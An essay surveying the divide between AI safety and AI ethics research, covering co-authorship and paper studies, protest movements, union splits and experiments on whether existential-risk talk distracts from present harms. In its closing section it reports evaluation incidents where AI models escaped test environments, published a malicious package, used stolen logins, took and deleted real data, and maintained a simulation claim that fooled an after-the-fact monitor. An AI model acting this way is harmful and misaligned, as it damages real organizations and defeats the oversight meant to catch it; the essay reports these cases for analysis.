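Roytburg and Miller's map of co-authors, in which about 83% of links stay inside one category, is the best-known evidence that the two communities are separate. The share is lower for each community, at 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher. Such figures also depend heavily on how one treats links between two "mixed" authors, because mixed authors make up half the map.

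To test whether the separation was more than chance, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors while keeping the network unchanged. In the shuffled networks, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 16.9% in the real network. The difference is statistically significant but not very large.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that a handful of people hold the two sides together is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was 86.4% in the shuffled networks. Almost any group of scientists depends on a few prolific collaborators. Roytburg and Miller are right that contact between the fields would suffer if those people left, but contact within each field would suffer too.

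Co-authorship shows who works together but not what people write about each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what they write. Its ethics collection consists of all 1,775 FAccT and AIES papers since 2018. AI safety has no conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The search ended in July 2025.

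A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and *integration* is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which sorts the papers into four kinds:

| Kind of paper | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
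|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the papers, 95.4% were disengaged. Only 32 were confrontational, and 26 of those came from AI ethics. Typical ones argue that fears about loss of control assume abilities that AI systems often lack, or that talk of extinction hides the harm AI already does. This supports Häggström's impression that the open hostility comes mostly from the AI ethics side. Safety papers mentioned AI ethics more often (40%) than ethics papers mentioned AI safety (25%), but they seldom did more than mention it.

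"Disengagement" is a misleading name for the largest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can only show that a paper doesn't discuss those tensions, not why. A paper on how one part of a neural network does arithmetic will score 1 on both scales, and so will a paper on bias in bail decisions, though neither author had any reason to bring up the other field.

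The scoring is usable but imprecise. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons, changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, and reached 0.68 and 0.62, so these higher figures partly reflect how persuasive the model was. Errors of this size could easily double or halve the count of 32 confrontational papers, but they could hardly overturn the finding that the two sides mostly ignore each other rather than argue.

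More importantly, the collection leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. It also omits open letters, statements and newspaper articles, where nearly every well-known exchange between the two sides took place.

The few papers that engage with the other field often cover similar topics, whether they attack it or try to bridge the two. Roughly a third of each kind deal with moral reasoning or how to teach a system what people want, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. A bridging paper might combine a safety technique for giving a model certain values with a discussion of whose values those should be. A confrontational paper would more likely argue that no single set of values could represent everybody. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness to attack, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confrontational papers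 do. The two fields therefore share a small area of concern, and their disagreement there is more about whose values an AI system should follow than about when harm will occur.

### What researchers say about the gap

Counting papers can't explain why safety and ethics researchers keep apart, but Bo and colleagues came closer by asking researchers themselves. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, most of whom they found through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring the two communities together. They mainly asked why so few studies of AI harm involve human participants, but the divide between safety and ethics also came up.

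The interviewees mostly did not describe a clash of aims. One, who worked on the philosophical side, said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". The obstacles they described were practical. They didn't know whom to approach in the other field, their supervisors discouraged them, or their universities had nothing in place to support joint work. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than the others. The conference got mixed reviews. One interviewee, who works on governance, said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought that the attempts at bridging had been superficial that year.

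Bo and colleagues found a disagreement about evidence. When asked how useful various methods would be against four risks, technical researchers had a weaker preference for studies with human participants than social researchers did. One technical student suspected that interviews and similar material were easier to manipulate than numbers. A social researcher complained of an "obsession with scaling" that made colleagues dismiss a careful study of ten people. Haas's definition rules out this kind of difference within one epistemic community, though the disagreement runs between disciplines and only roughly follows the line between safety and ethics.

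The groups gave surprisingly similar ratings to how serious each risk was. Overall, respondents rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks, and biased decisions as the more imminent. This agreement almost certainly doesn't extend to everyone in the two communities, so it doesn't show that the rift is small. People who attend a conference on uniting safety and ethics have already decided that the other side is worth listening to, and Bender, for example, would be unlikely to rate extinction as a high risk. The survey also sorted people by discipline instead of asking which community they belonged to. The survey, in which 77 of 93 people named more than one research area as their own, is good evidence that a middle group exists, but not of how large that group is.

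### What the silence implies

Factions that fight over a common programme cannot ignore each other. After 1869 the two suffrage associations wanted the same recruits, donors and reform, so a gain for one could be a loss for the other, and each had to explain to supporters why they should not join its rival. By contrast, an AI safety paper on neural networks does not compete for readers with an AI ethics paper on bail decisions. Researchers in both communities can get tenure, run conferences and train students without forming an opinion of the other side, and judging by their papers, most do.

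The two fields do compete for outsiders' attention and funding. Ministers can meet only so many experts, newspapers have limited front-page space, and some foundations fund only one kind of AI work. This competition would explain why the quarrel is much more prominent in open letters than in conference proceedings, and why the claim that one field distracts from the other is central to it. It would also mean that a few dozen prominent people do most of the arguing on behalf of thousands who don't take part.

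Nobody has measured how much neighbouring fields normally write about each other, so the silence between AI safety and AI ethics is hard to interpret. Heart specialists and cancer specialists presumably write very little about each other's priorities either, and no one speaks of a cardiology–oncology divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare AI safety and AI ethics with another such pair, so their 95.4% figure can't show that the two are unusually estranged. It does show that they are not constantly arguing, contrary to what a comparison with warring factions would suggest.

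If AI safety and AI ethics were never one group and mostly leave each other alone, some conclusions from older schisms don't apply to them. The American suffrage associations could merge in 1890 because they could combine their members, officers and constitutional aim, and their leaders could negotiate terms that bound their organizations. AI safety and AI ethics have no officers, so an agreement between Gebru and Tegmark need not affect a doctoral student working on interpretability. Pessimistic forecasts based on those schisms don't apply either, because a movement that splits may lose members who are tired of the infighting, but a research community can coexist with a hostile one for decades as long as it keeps its own students, conferences and money.

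## Is a mass movement about AI forming, and would the comparisons then fit?

Most people who march against AI seem to belong to neither the AI safety nor the AI ethics research community. The suffrage, climate and anti-slavery campaigns were mass movements, so comparisons with them might fit a popular movement against AI quite well even if they fit those two communities badly.

### How many people march

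Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, at Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). One of them, Joseph Miller, now runs the group. The crowds have grown since. The counts below come from two Transformer reports, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* and *The AI safety movement needs normies*; KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026); and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

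| Date | Place and organizers | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses, Irreplaceable | About two dozen outside OpenAI's office | KQED |
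| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI | About 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | London, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | Mills |

These figures are uncertain. MIT Technology Review's reporter saw "a couple hundred" people at the February march, according to *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026). Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including the assembly afterwards, and a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". The November figure comes from a short report on a small news site and is probably PauseAI's own.

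Nobody seems to have published a national total for the October walkout, whose organizers demanded a freeze on AI development. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports "dozens" of people at one state university campus. If the other sites were similar, between one and three thousand people took part nationwide.

Far more people sign up than march. Foot reports that tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and that a resigning Anthropic researcher had warned about extinction. But filling in a form takes much less effort than giving up a Saturday, and the group's next big rally drew about a thousand people.

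In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike to protest the development of superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside DeepMind's London office, told Transformer that Gandhi had inspired him and that a one-day protest is "not how you pressure them". The strikers targeted AI companies, whereas climate activists who fast usually make demands of governments. Trazzi went on to organize the San Francisco march of March 2026.

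Opposition to the data centers that run AI is more scattered but probably larger. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted 142 local groups in 24 US states between May 2024 and March 2025. In Britain, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centers on the weekend of the February march. Unlike the marchers, the neighbours of a planned data center have a specific local council decision that they can win or lose.

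### Do safety and ethics campaigners march together?

In February 2026, PauseAI, which worries mainly about extinction, marched in London with Pull the Plug, which *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as a new group focused on AI's existing harms. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded both Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that nobody had to choose between them. Outside DeepMind, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they disagreed about much but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

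In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger sayyesdono complained of "Doomer anti AGI rhetoric" from speakers and thought that it hyped the technology. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, made a very similar criticism of the pause letter in 2023.

By the end of the year the two groups were leading separate marches two weeks apart. PauseAI's November rally demanded a moratorium on advanced AI. Pull The Plug's December march was about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, environmental damage and harm to women, trans people and racial minorities, according to its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. The call to march did not mention extinction, although some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us". The groups were not necessarily at odds, since Pull The Plug invited "any and all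 organisations" to join its march.

The American walkout had the broadest alliance. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable in August 2026. The partners listed on its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page include the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. No research institute from the AI safety or AI ethics community is among them. Researchers appear on the page mainly in quotations. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI are quoted on the chance that AI kills everyone, next to accusations that AI companies are stealing work and wrecking the climate.

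A few researchers do attend the marches. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the one in San Francisco. In London the crowd heard Rachael Kent, a King's College lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, but she talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". So the activists have formed a loose alliance, which the researchers have not. Neither research community deserves credit for it, and there is little reason to expect it to heal their rift.

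### The argument for a movement

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, made the fullest case for a mass movement on AI in a 2025 report. It found that most AI advocacy had been "insider-focused", slow and cut off from public energy. It argued that movements suit a technology that changes fast and unpredictably, because they can press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wants.

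The insiders had won some victories by then, as Transformer recounts. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, Britain founded its AI Security Institute, and the European Union put testing and transparency rules into its AI Act. But insiders who depend on knowing the right officials lose their influence when those officials leave. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU also moved to weaken and delay its own law.

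In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab named five things a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political openings. In mid-2025 it found all five weak or scattered. Hollywood writers had struck over AI scripts, Google staff had forced the company out of a Pentagon drone project, and activists had rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, but nobody had joined these efforts.

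Some of this has changed. Irreplaceable exists to join such fights, and September 2026 looks like a trigger event, though a mild one compared with the lab's example, the Chernobyl disaster. Political openings have appeared too. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government refused. There is still no leader. The lab had suggested Geoffrey Hinton and Timnit Gebru, one from each side of the divide, but it is hard to imagine the followers of either accepting the other.

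### What activists borrow from climate and abolition

Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, says a shared goal lets groups in the climate movement use very different tactics. Transformer adds that the movement made a distant danger tangible by tying it to harm people already notice, such as traffic pollution. That is harder with AI. Fewer cars reduce both smog and warming, but correcting a biased lending program does nothing to keep a future AI system under control. A freeze on new models or data centers might serve both the AI safety and AI ethics groups, which may be why marchers with such different worries settle on it.

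Jeffrey Heninger drew more cautious lessons in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. American environmentalism had support in both parties in the 1980s and is now among the country's most partisan issues. Heninger thinks this was avoidable. Environmentalists allied themselves with rising Democrats such as Al Gore and neglected Republicans who might have been interested. Their allies lost fights over badly designed measures, including a 1993 energy tax full of exemptions for favoured industries. Environmental groups also adopted their allies' positions on unrelated issues, which alienated people who agreed with them about rivers but not about abortion. Finally, they shifted their attention from local problems, where unlikely partnerships are common, to climate change.

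Heninger blames fossil fuel companies more than environmentalists for the polarization of climate, and admits that one movement is limited evidence for advice. Still, the walkout's partner list looks like the alliance he warns against. Most partners are progressive groups, and one is called Schools Drop ICE, after the US immigration enforcement agency. Local fights over data centers look more like the early environmentalism he admires. Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, used to work in environmental policy and wants to avoid the same polarization "at all costs".

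Joseph Miller draws hope from British abolition because he says it changed the public's mind "very quickly". The movement also combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support, and campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions in 1792 alone. But the ban on the slave trade came twenty years after the founding committee formed in 1787, and ending slavery in the colonies took about thirty more. Abolition is therefore good evidence that the public can turn against a profitable industry, but it gives little reason to expect this to happen within the few years that many PauseAI supporters think remain before dangerous AI.

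Irreplaceable took its slogan from the nuclear freeze campaign. According to its page, a million people filled New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The march did come first, but the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe the following year, and the treaty that removed them came in 1987, when the Soviet Union had a different leader. Historians have not settled how much the marchers contributed. PauseAI's London crowds are also far smaller. They grew from about 300 to about 1,000 in nine months, and if they kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach a million in early 2031.

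### Leicht's objections, a year on

The best-known case against building a mass movement about AI is Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. Leicht argues that movements hold together by committing to specific demands, so dropping one feels like betrayal, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power used in training, would by then have been stuck with an unworkable demand. Leicht's example of a demand that works is Brexit, because the Leave campaign united people with very different grievances behind one simple act.

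So far, events have gone against Leicht on this point. "Pause", "freeze" and "ban superintelligence" are simple enough demands to outlast several generations of models, and PauseAI has asked for much the same thing since 2023. Some legislators have adopted the idea, as in the British letter and the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Leicht could fairly answer that someone still has to turn these slogans into policy by deciding which systems a freeze covers and who checks compliance. The demands also vary by group. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force, while PauseAI asked company heads in February to support a pause publicly.

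His second objection has held up better. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their followers, because everyone could see whether fewer people died. There is no comparable measure for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally. Blocking a data center is a visible victory, which probably helps explain its appeal to protesters, but it's a poor measure of whether AI has become safer.

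Leicht also expected other causes to capture the movement. He thought people would join because they disliked big companies or worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, and that these concerns would push extinction aside. The signs at the walkout support his prediction, since protesters outside OpenAI held up "Water For People, Not Data Centers". But "capture" implies that the movement originally belonged to safety advocates, and Irreplaceable's founders came from elsewhere. They took up the safety researchers' warnings because these strengthened their own case.

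Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First also replies in Transformer that Congress will act on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that it will listen to the organized groups that show up. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so people who campaign on it may need allies to be heard at all. Leicht's alternative is narrow groups, each with its own constituency and issue. His model is Encode, a youth organization that worked on laws against AI-made images of child abuse.

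Leicht's last worry was that if donors were seen to be building a movement, politicians would discount even the support that had arisen by itself. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he credits this partly to their belief that the public opposition was genuine. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) later dismissed that September's protests as staged. But Eastman was writing for a conservative blog, and the British letter and the Sanders bill suggest that at least some politicians were not put off.

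### Can a radical wing help a group outside its own cause?

Leicht also feared that protesters would discredit the experts. Sociologists call the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing the *radical flank effect*, and there is some evidence that it can be helpful. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, reported in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). The 2,772 participants read about a moderate group and another faction of the same movement. The moderate group stayed the same, while the researchers varied how radical the other faction's agenda and tactics were.

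Radical tactics, such as destroying property, raised support for the moderate group, while a radical agenda didn't. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by contrast, identified with them more and therefore supported them more. But they only read short descriptions on a screen, and people whose lives a protest has disrupted may react differently. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, which annoyed the public by blocking major roads in 2021 and declared that it had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

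The contrast works only if people see the roadblockers and the lobbyists as two kinds of insulation campaigner. Otherwise they have no reason to compare them. Leicht adds, from his reading of the research, that people must also see the two as clearly separate organizations. A hunger striker outside DeepMind might well make a safety think tank that wants outside audits look reasonable. It is much less obvious that the striker helps a sociologist who studies bias in hiring software, unless the public thinks of both as critics of AI.

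The public may think that way. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack at once. It and the protest group Stop AI had also condemned violence in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat attributed to a Stop AI activist. Transformer found that many people outside the AI world cheered the attack online out of anger at billionaires rather than fear of extinction.

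If outsiders lump every critic of AI together like this, ethics researchers could gain from the safety movement's radicals or equally share the blame for them. PauseAI's membership still surged five months after the attack. This is only weak evidence that the attack did no lasting damage, since the dramatic news in September could have hidden much of its effect.

### The unions and the data centers

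The clearest split over AI inside an existing mass movement is in organized labor. According to Bomey (2026), *Unions split over data centers, AI*, the electricians' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data center construction, which brings their members work. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, want to keep driverless taxis and trucks off the road unless a human safety operator is on board. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, is pressing states to bar employers from monitoring workers with AI and to require human oversight when AI systems make health care decisions. National Nurses United, an AFL-CIO member like the electricians' and plumbers' unions, was a partner in the walkout to freeze AI.

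This split among unions looks much more like the older rifts than the divide between AI safety and AI ethics does. The unions have a common origin and millions of dues-paying members, and their elected leaders can make agreements on the members' behalf. They don't dispute the facts. An electrician can accept that AI will put truck drivers out of work and still want to wire the building. The unions disagree over who gains and who loses, which Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell institute, describes as "One loses, the other might gain". The suffragists divided over the same question in 1869, when Black men stood to get the vote before any woman did.

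Labor's own history has an even closer precedent. In the early 2010s the Laborers' union backed the Keystone XL oil pipeline for the construction jobs, and National Nurses United opposed it because of the climate. This was a rift but not a schism, because neither union left the AFL-CIO over the pipeline. The same is true of the dispute over data centers so far.

The resemblance makes the older cases more useful here. Unions whose interests differ can bargain. Wheaton says many unions will support new technology if it comes with training and doesn't replace jobs, which is roughly what a bargain would need. The building trades could, for instance, accept limits on driverless trucks in return for the Teamsters' support on construction. An AI safety researcher and an AI ethics researcher who disagree about whether AI could escape human control have nothing comparable to trade.

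## Does the dispute over present and future harm have a precedent?

In most older rifts, such as those among suffragists and animal advocates, both sides agreed that something was wrong and fought over what to do first or how far to go. In the AI rift, by contrast, few people in AI safety deny that biased software does harm, but many AI ethics researchers have denied that an AI catastrophe is a real prospect. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, called that prospect "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as Häggström reports, and Melanie Mitchell dismissed it as "just science fiction".

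The difference from earlier disputes is therefore narrower than "present harm against future harm". One side accepts that both problems are real, while much of the other accepts only its own. The closest precedent is probably the feminist dispute over pornography, because some feminists denied that pornography was wrong in itself, but both sides were arguing about films and magazines that already existed.

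### Facts and values

The AI dispute is partly factual (how likely a catastrophe is, and how soon it could come) and partly moral (whose harm should come first). Many arguments depend on both. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, presents existential risk as an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated corporate power, partly because it sees no good evidence for the risk. If strong evidence appeared, much of that argument would fail, however harmful surveillance is.

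Doubts about the facts can also change priorities outside AI. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) links criticism of arguments for this thesis to longtermism, because many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading threat to humanity. If the threat is less likely than they think, present AI harm, poverty, global health and climate change all become relatively more important.

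Evidence could settle some of the factual disagreement. Researchers can't test extinction directly, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes testing the steps that would have to come first. The tests would measure how long AI systems can operate on their own, how soon people notice dangerous behaviour, whether attempts to intervene work, and how well institutions recover from disruption. The paper concedes that any final estimate of the risk would still depend on assumptions about events nobody has observed.

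For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated present and future risks on the same scale. On average, they rated the severity of AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 3.49 out of 5 and that of harm from acting on false information at 3.44. But they put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (confidence interval 16.9–26.4%) and 12.8% for false information (8.9–18.1%). The intervals show how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is. Catastrophic harm also presumably includes many events far short of extinction.

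No measurement can settle the moral disagreement. Two people could agree that the chance of extinction is 1% and still disagree about whether preventing it should come before addressing the harm that AI already does in poor countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* includes the complaint that rich countries' focus on existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". On the other side, the title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to critics of talk about existential risk, suggests a principle that many safety researchers hold: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

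Häggström thinks the moral disagreement matters less than it used to. Longtermists defended AI safety by pointing to the vast number of people who might live in the future, and he still accepts that argument. But if AI could kill everyone within a few years, people who care only about those alive today have enough reason to worry. He therefore advises safety researchers to use the longtermist argument less in public, and everyone to stop calling the two kinds of risk "near-term" and "long-term". If he is right, most of the remaining disagreement is about facts. That should make it easier to resolve in principle, though predictions about unprecedented events are especially hard to check.

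### Who says that whom is distracting?

The claim that talk of future AI risks distracts from present harms is older than the open letters of 2023. In 2016, the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* of a blind spot in AI research. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, could draw attention from pressing problems. After the letters, a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

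These examples fit Häggström's observation that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from AI ethics. He found that safety researchers almost never complained about AI ethicists' work, but were annoyed by demands that they stop talking about their own work. Geoffrey Hinton came fairly close to complaining when he said in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his. But he was ranking two problems, and elsewhere he called for urgent action on both.

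Häggström, who writes from the safety side, also speculates about psychological reasons for the ethicists' dismissiveness, such as a habit of opening talks with jokes about the *Terminator* films. A simpler explanation is that the asymmetry follows from the factual disagreement. Someone who thinks one kind of harm is a myth has a reason to ask others to stop, while someone who believes in both kinds does not. Safety researchers were also getting most of the new attention in 2023, so they had little need to ask ethicists to stop. The asymmetry is therefore a poor guide to which side is more intolerant.

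It also doesn't show whether the distraction claim is true. Häggström uses a simple model to show what the claim assumes. Let A be the attention that AI safety receives, B the attention that AI ethics receives, and C the total. If C is fixed, every gain for A is a loss for B. But if alarm about extinction makes people more interested in AI's dangers generally, C grows too, and AI ethics loses attention only if C grows by less than A does. Researchers have tested in three ways whether that happens.

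### Three tests

Häggström cites a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who looked for signs that AI ethics had lost ground after the spring of that year, when GPT-4 and the open letters put extinction in the news. Most of the evidence suggested otherwise. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Several prominent ethics researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before.

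Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected Google searches for other AI topics. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Among the exceptions, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, and searches for copyright fell by as much. The estimates assume that no unmeasured event influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year full of AI news. One piece of Grunewald's evidence does support the distraction claim. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concerned subjects related to existential risk.

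The second test was an experiment by Friedrich, who asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in different orders. People who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias and gave somewhat more support to policies against it (a standardized effect of 0.23). Concern about safety and concern about bias were also positively correlated (0.28). With so few participants and several outcomes, the positive effect could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that answering the safety questions first distracted people from bias.

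Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran by far the largest test, with 10,800 people in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. All lived in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harm, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not tone.

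Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares the ratings of people who had read about existential threats with the control group's. "Significant" means that the difference was still statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
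|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | Not measured this way | +0.25, significant |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | Not measured this way | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

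The only result that looks like distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which did not recur in the larger Study 3. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

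This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. But participants could rate every harm highly, whereas the distraction claim is usually about ministers and foundations, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harm.

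Grunewald's evidence comes closest to answering this question, but it stops in 2023, and foundations often take months to approve a grant. It also can't show what AI ethics would have received without the letters. Interest in every aspect of AI rose sharply after ChatGPT, so AI ethics could have gained money and attention, but less than it would have otherwise. A proper test would compare similar foundations or legislatures that differed in how much they heard about extinction risk, and nobody seems to have done one.

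Other influences on where the effort goes may matter more. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that work on AI risks gravitates towards harms that the law already covers, that affect companies' profits or that are easy to identify. The paper does not test these suggestions, but if they are right, a new anti-discrimination rule would do more for research on bias than ending discussion of extinction would.

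### Is the danger still speculative?

Critics who call AI catastrophe speculative had a stronger case in 2023 than they do now. In July 2026, as Anthropic recounts in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. In August it found a fourth such incident, from January.

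The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a target computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

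At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September it changed its assessment. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. A research model stopped on its own once it realized the internet was real, but in most reruns from earlier points it kept attacking.

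These incidents affect the various claims called "speculative" differently. It's no longer speculative that AI systems will do serious harm their developers didn't intend, and will persist despite signs that the harm is real. There is less evidence that they pursue hidden aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. But it later described Mythos 5's conduct in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute as "a severe form of dishonesty". The claim that an AI system could defeat every attempt to stop it and do permanent damage to humanity still rests on inference.

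The incidents also provide some of the measurements proposed in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. The models worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours per run, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. Anthropic tested its monitoring tools on the three main incidents and found that the live ones would have caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. More reassuringly, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a simulated version, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But all the models said they were in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

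An AI ethics researcher could accept all of this but conclude that the incidents are a present harm, raising questions of negligence and liability that AI ethics is well equipped to study. People had configured the test wrongly, Anthropic had deliberately turned off the safeguards that its public models have, and the victims were real organizations that nobody had asked for consent. A critic can still think extinction is a fantasy after these incidents, but it is now much harder to maintain that safety researchers study a problem that exists only in thought experiments.

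### Present harm as the start of a catastrophe

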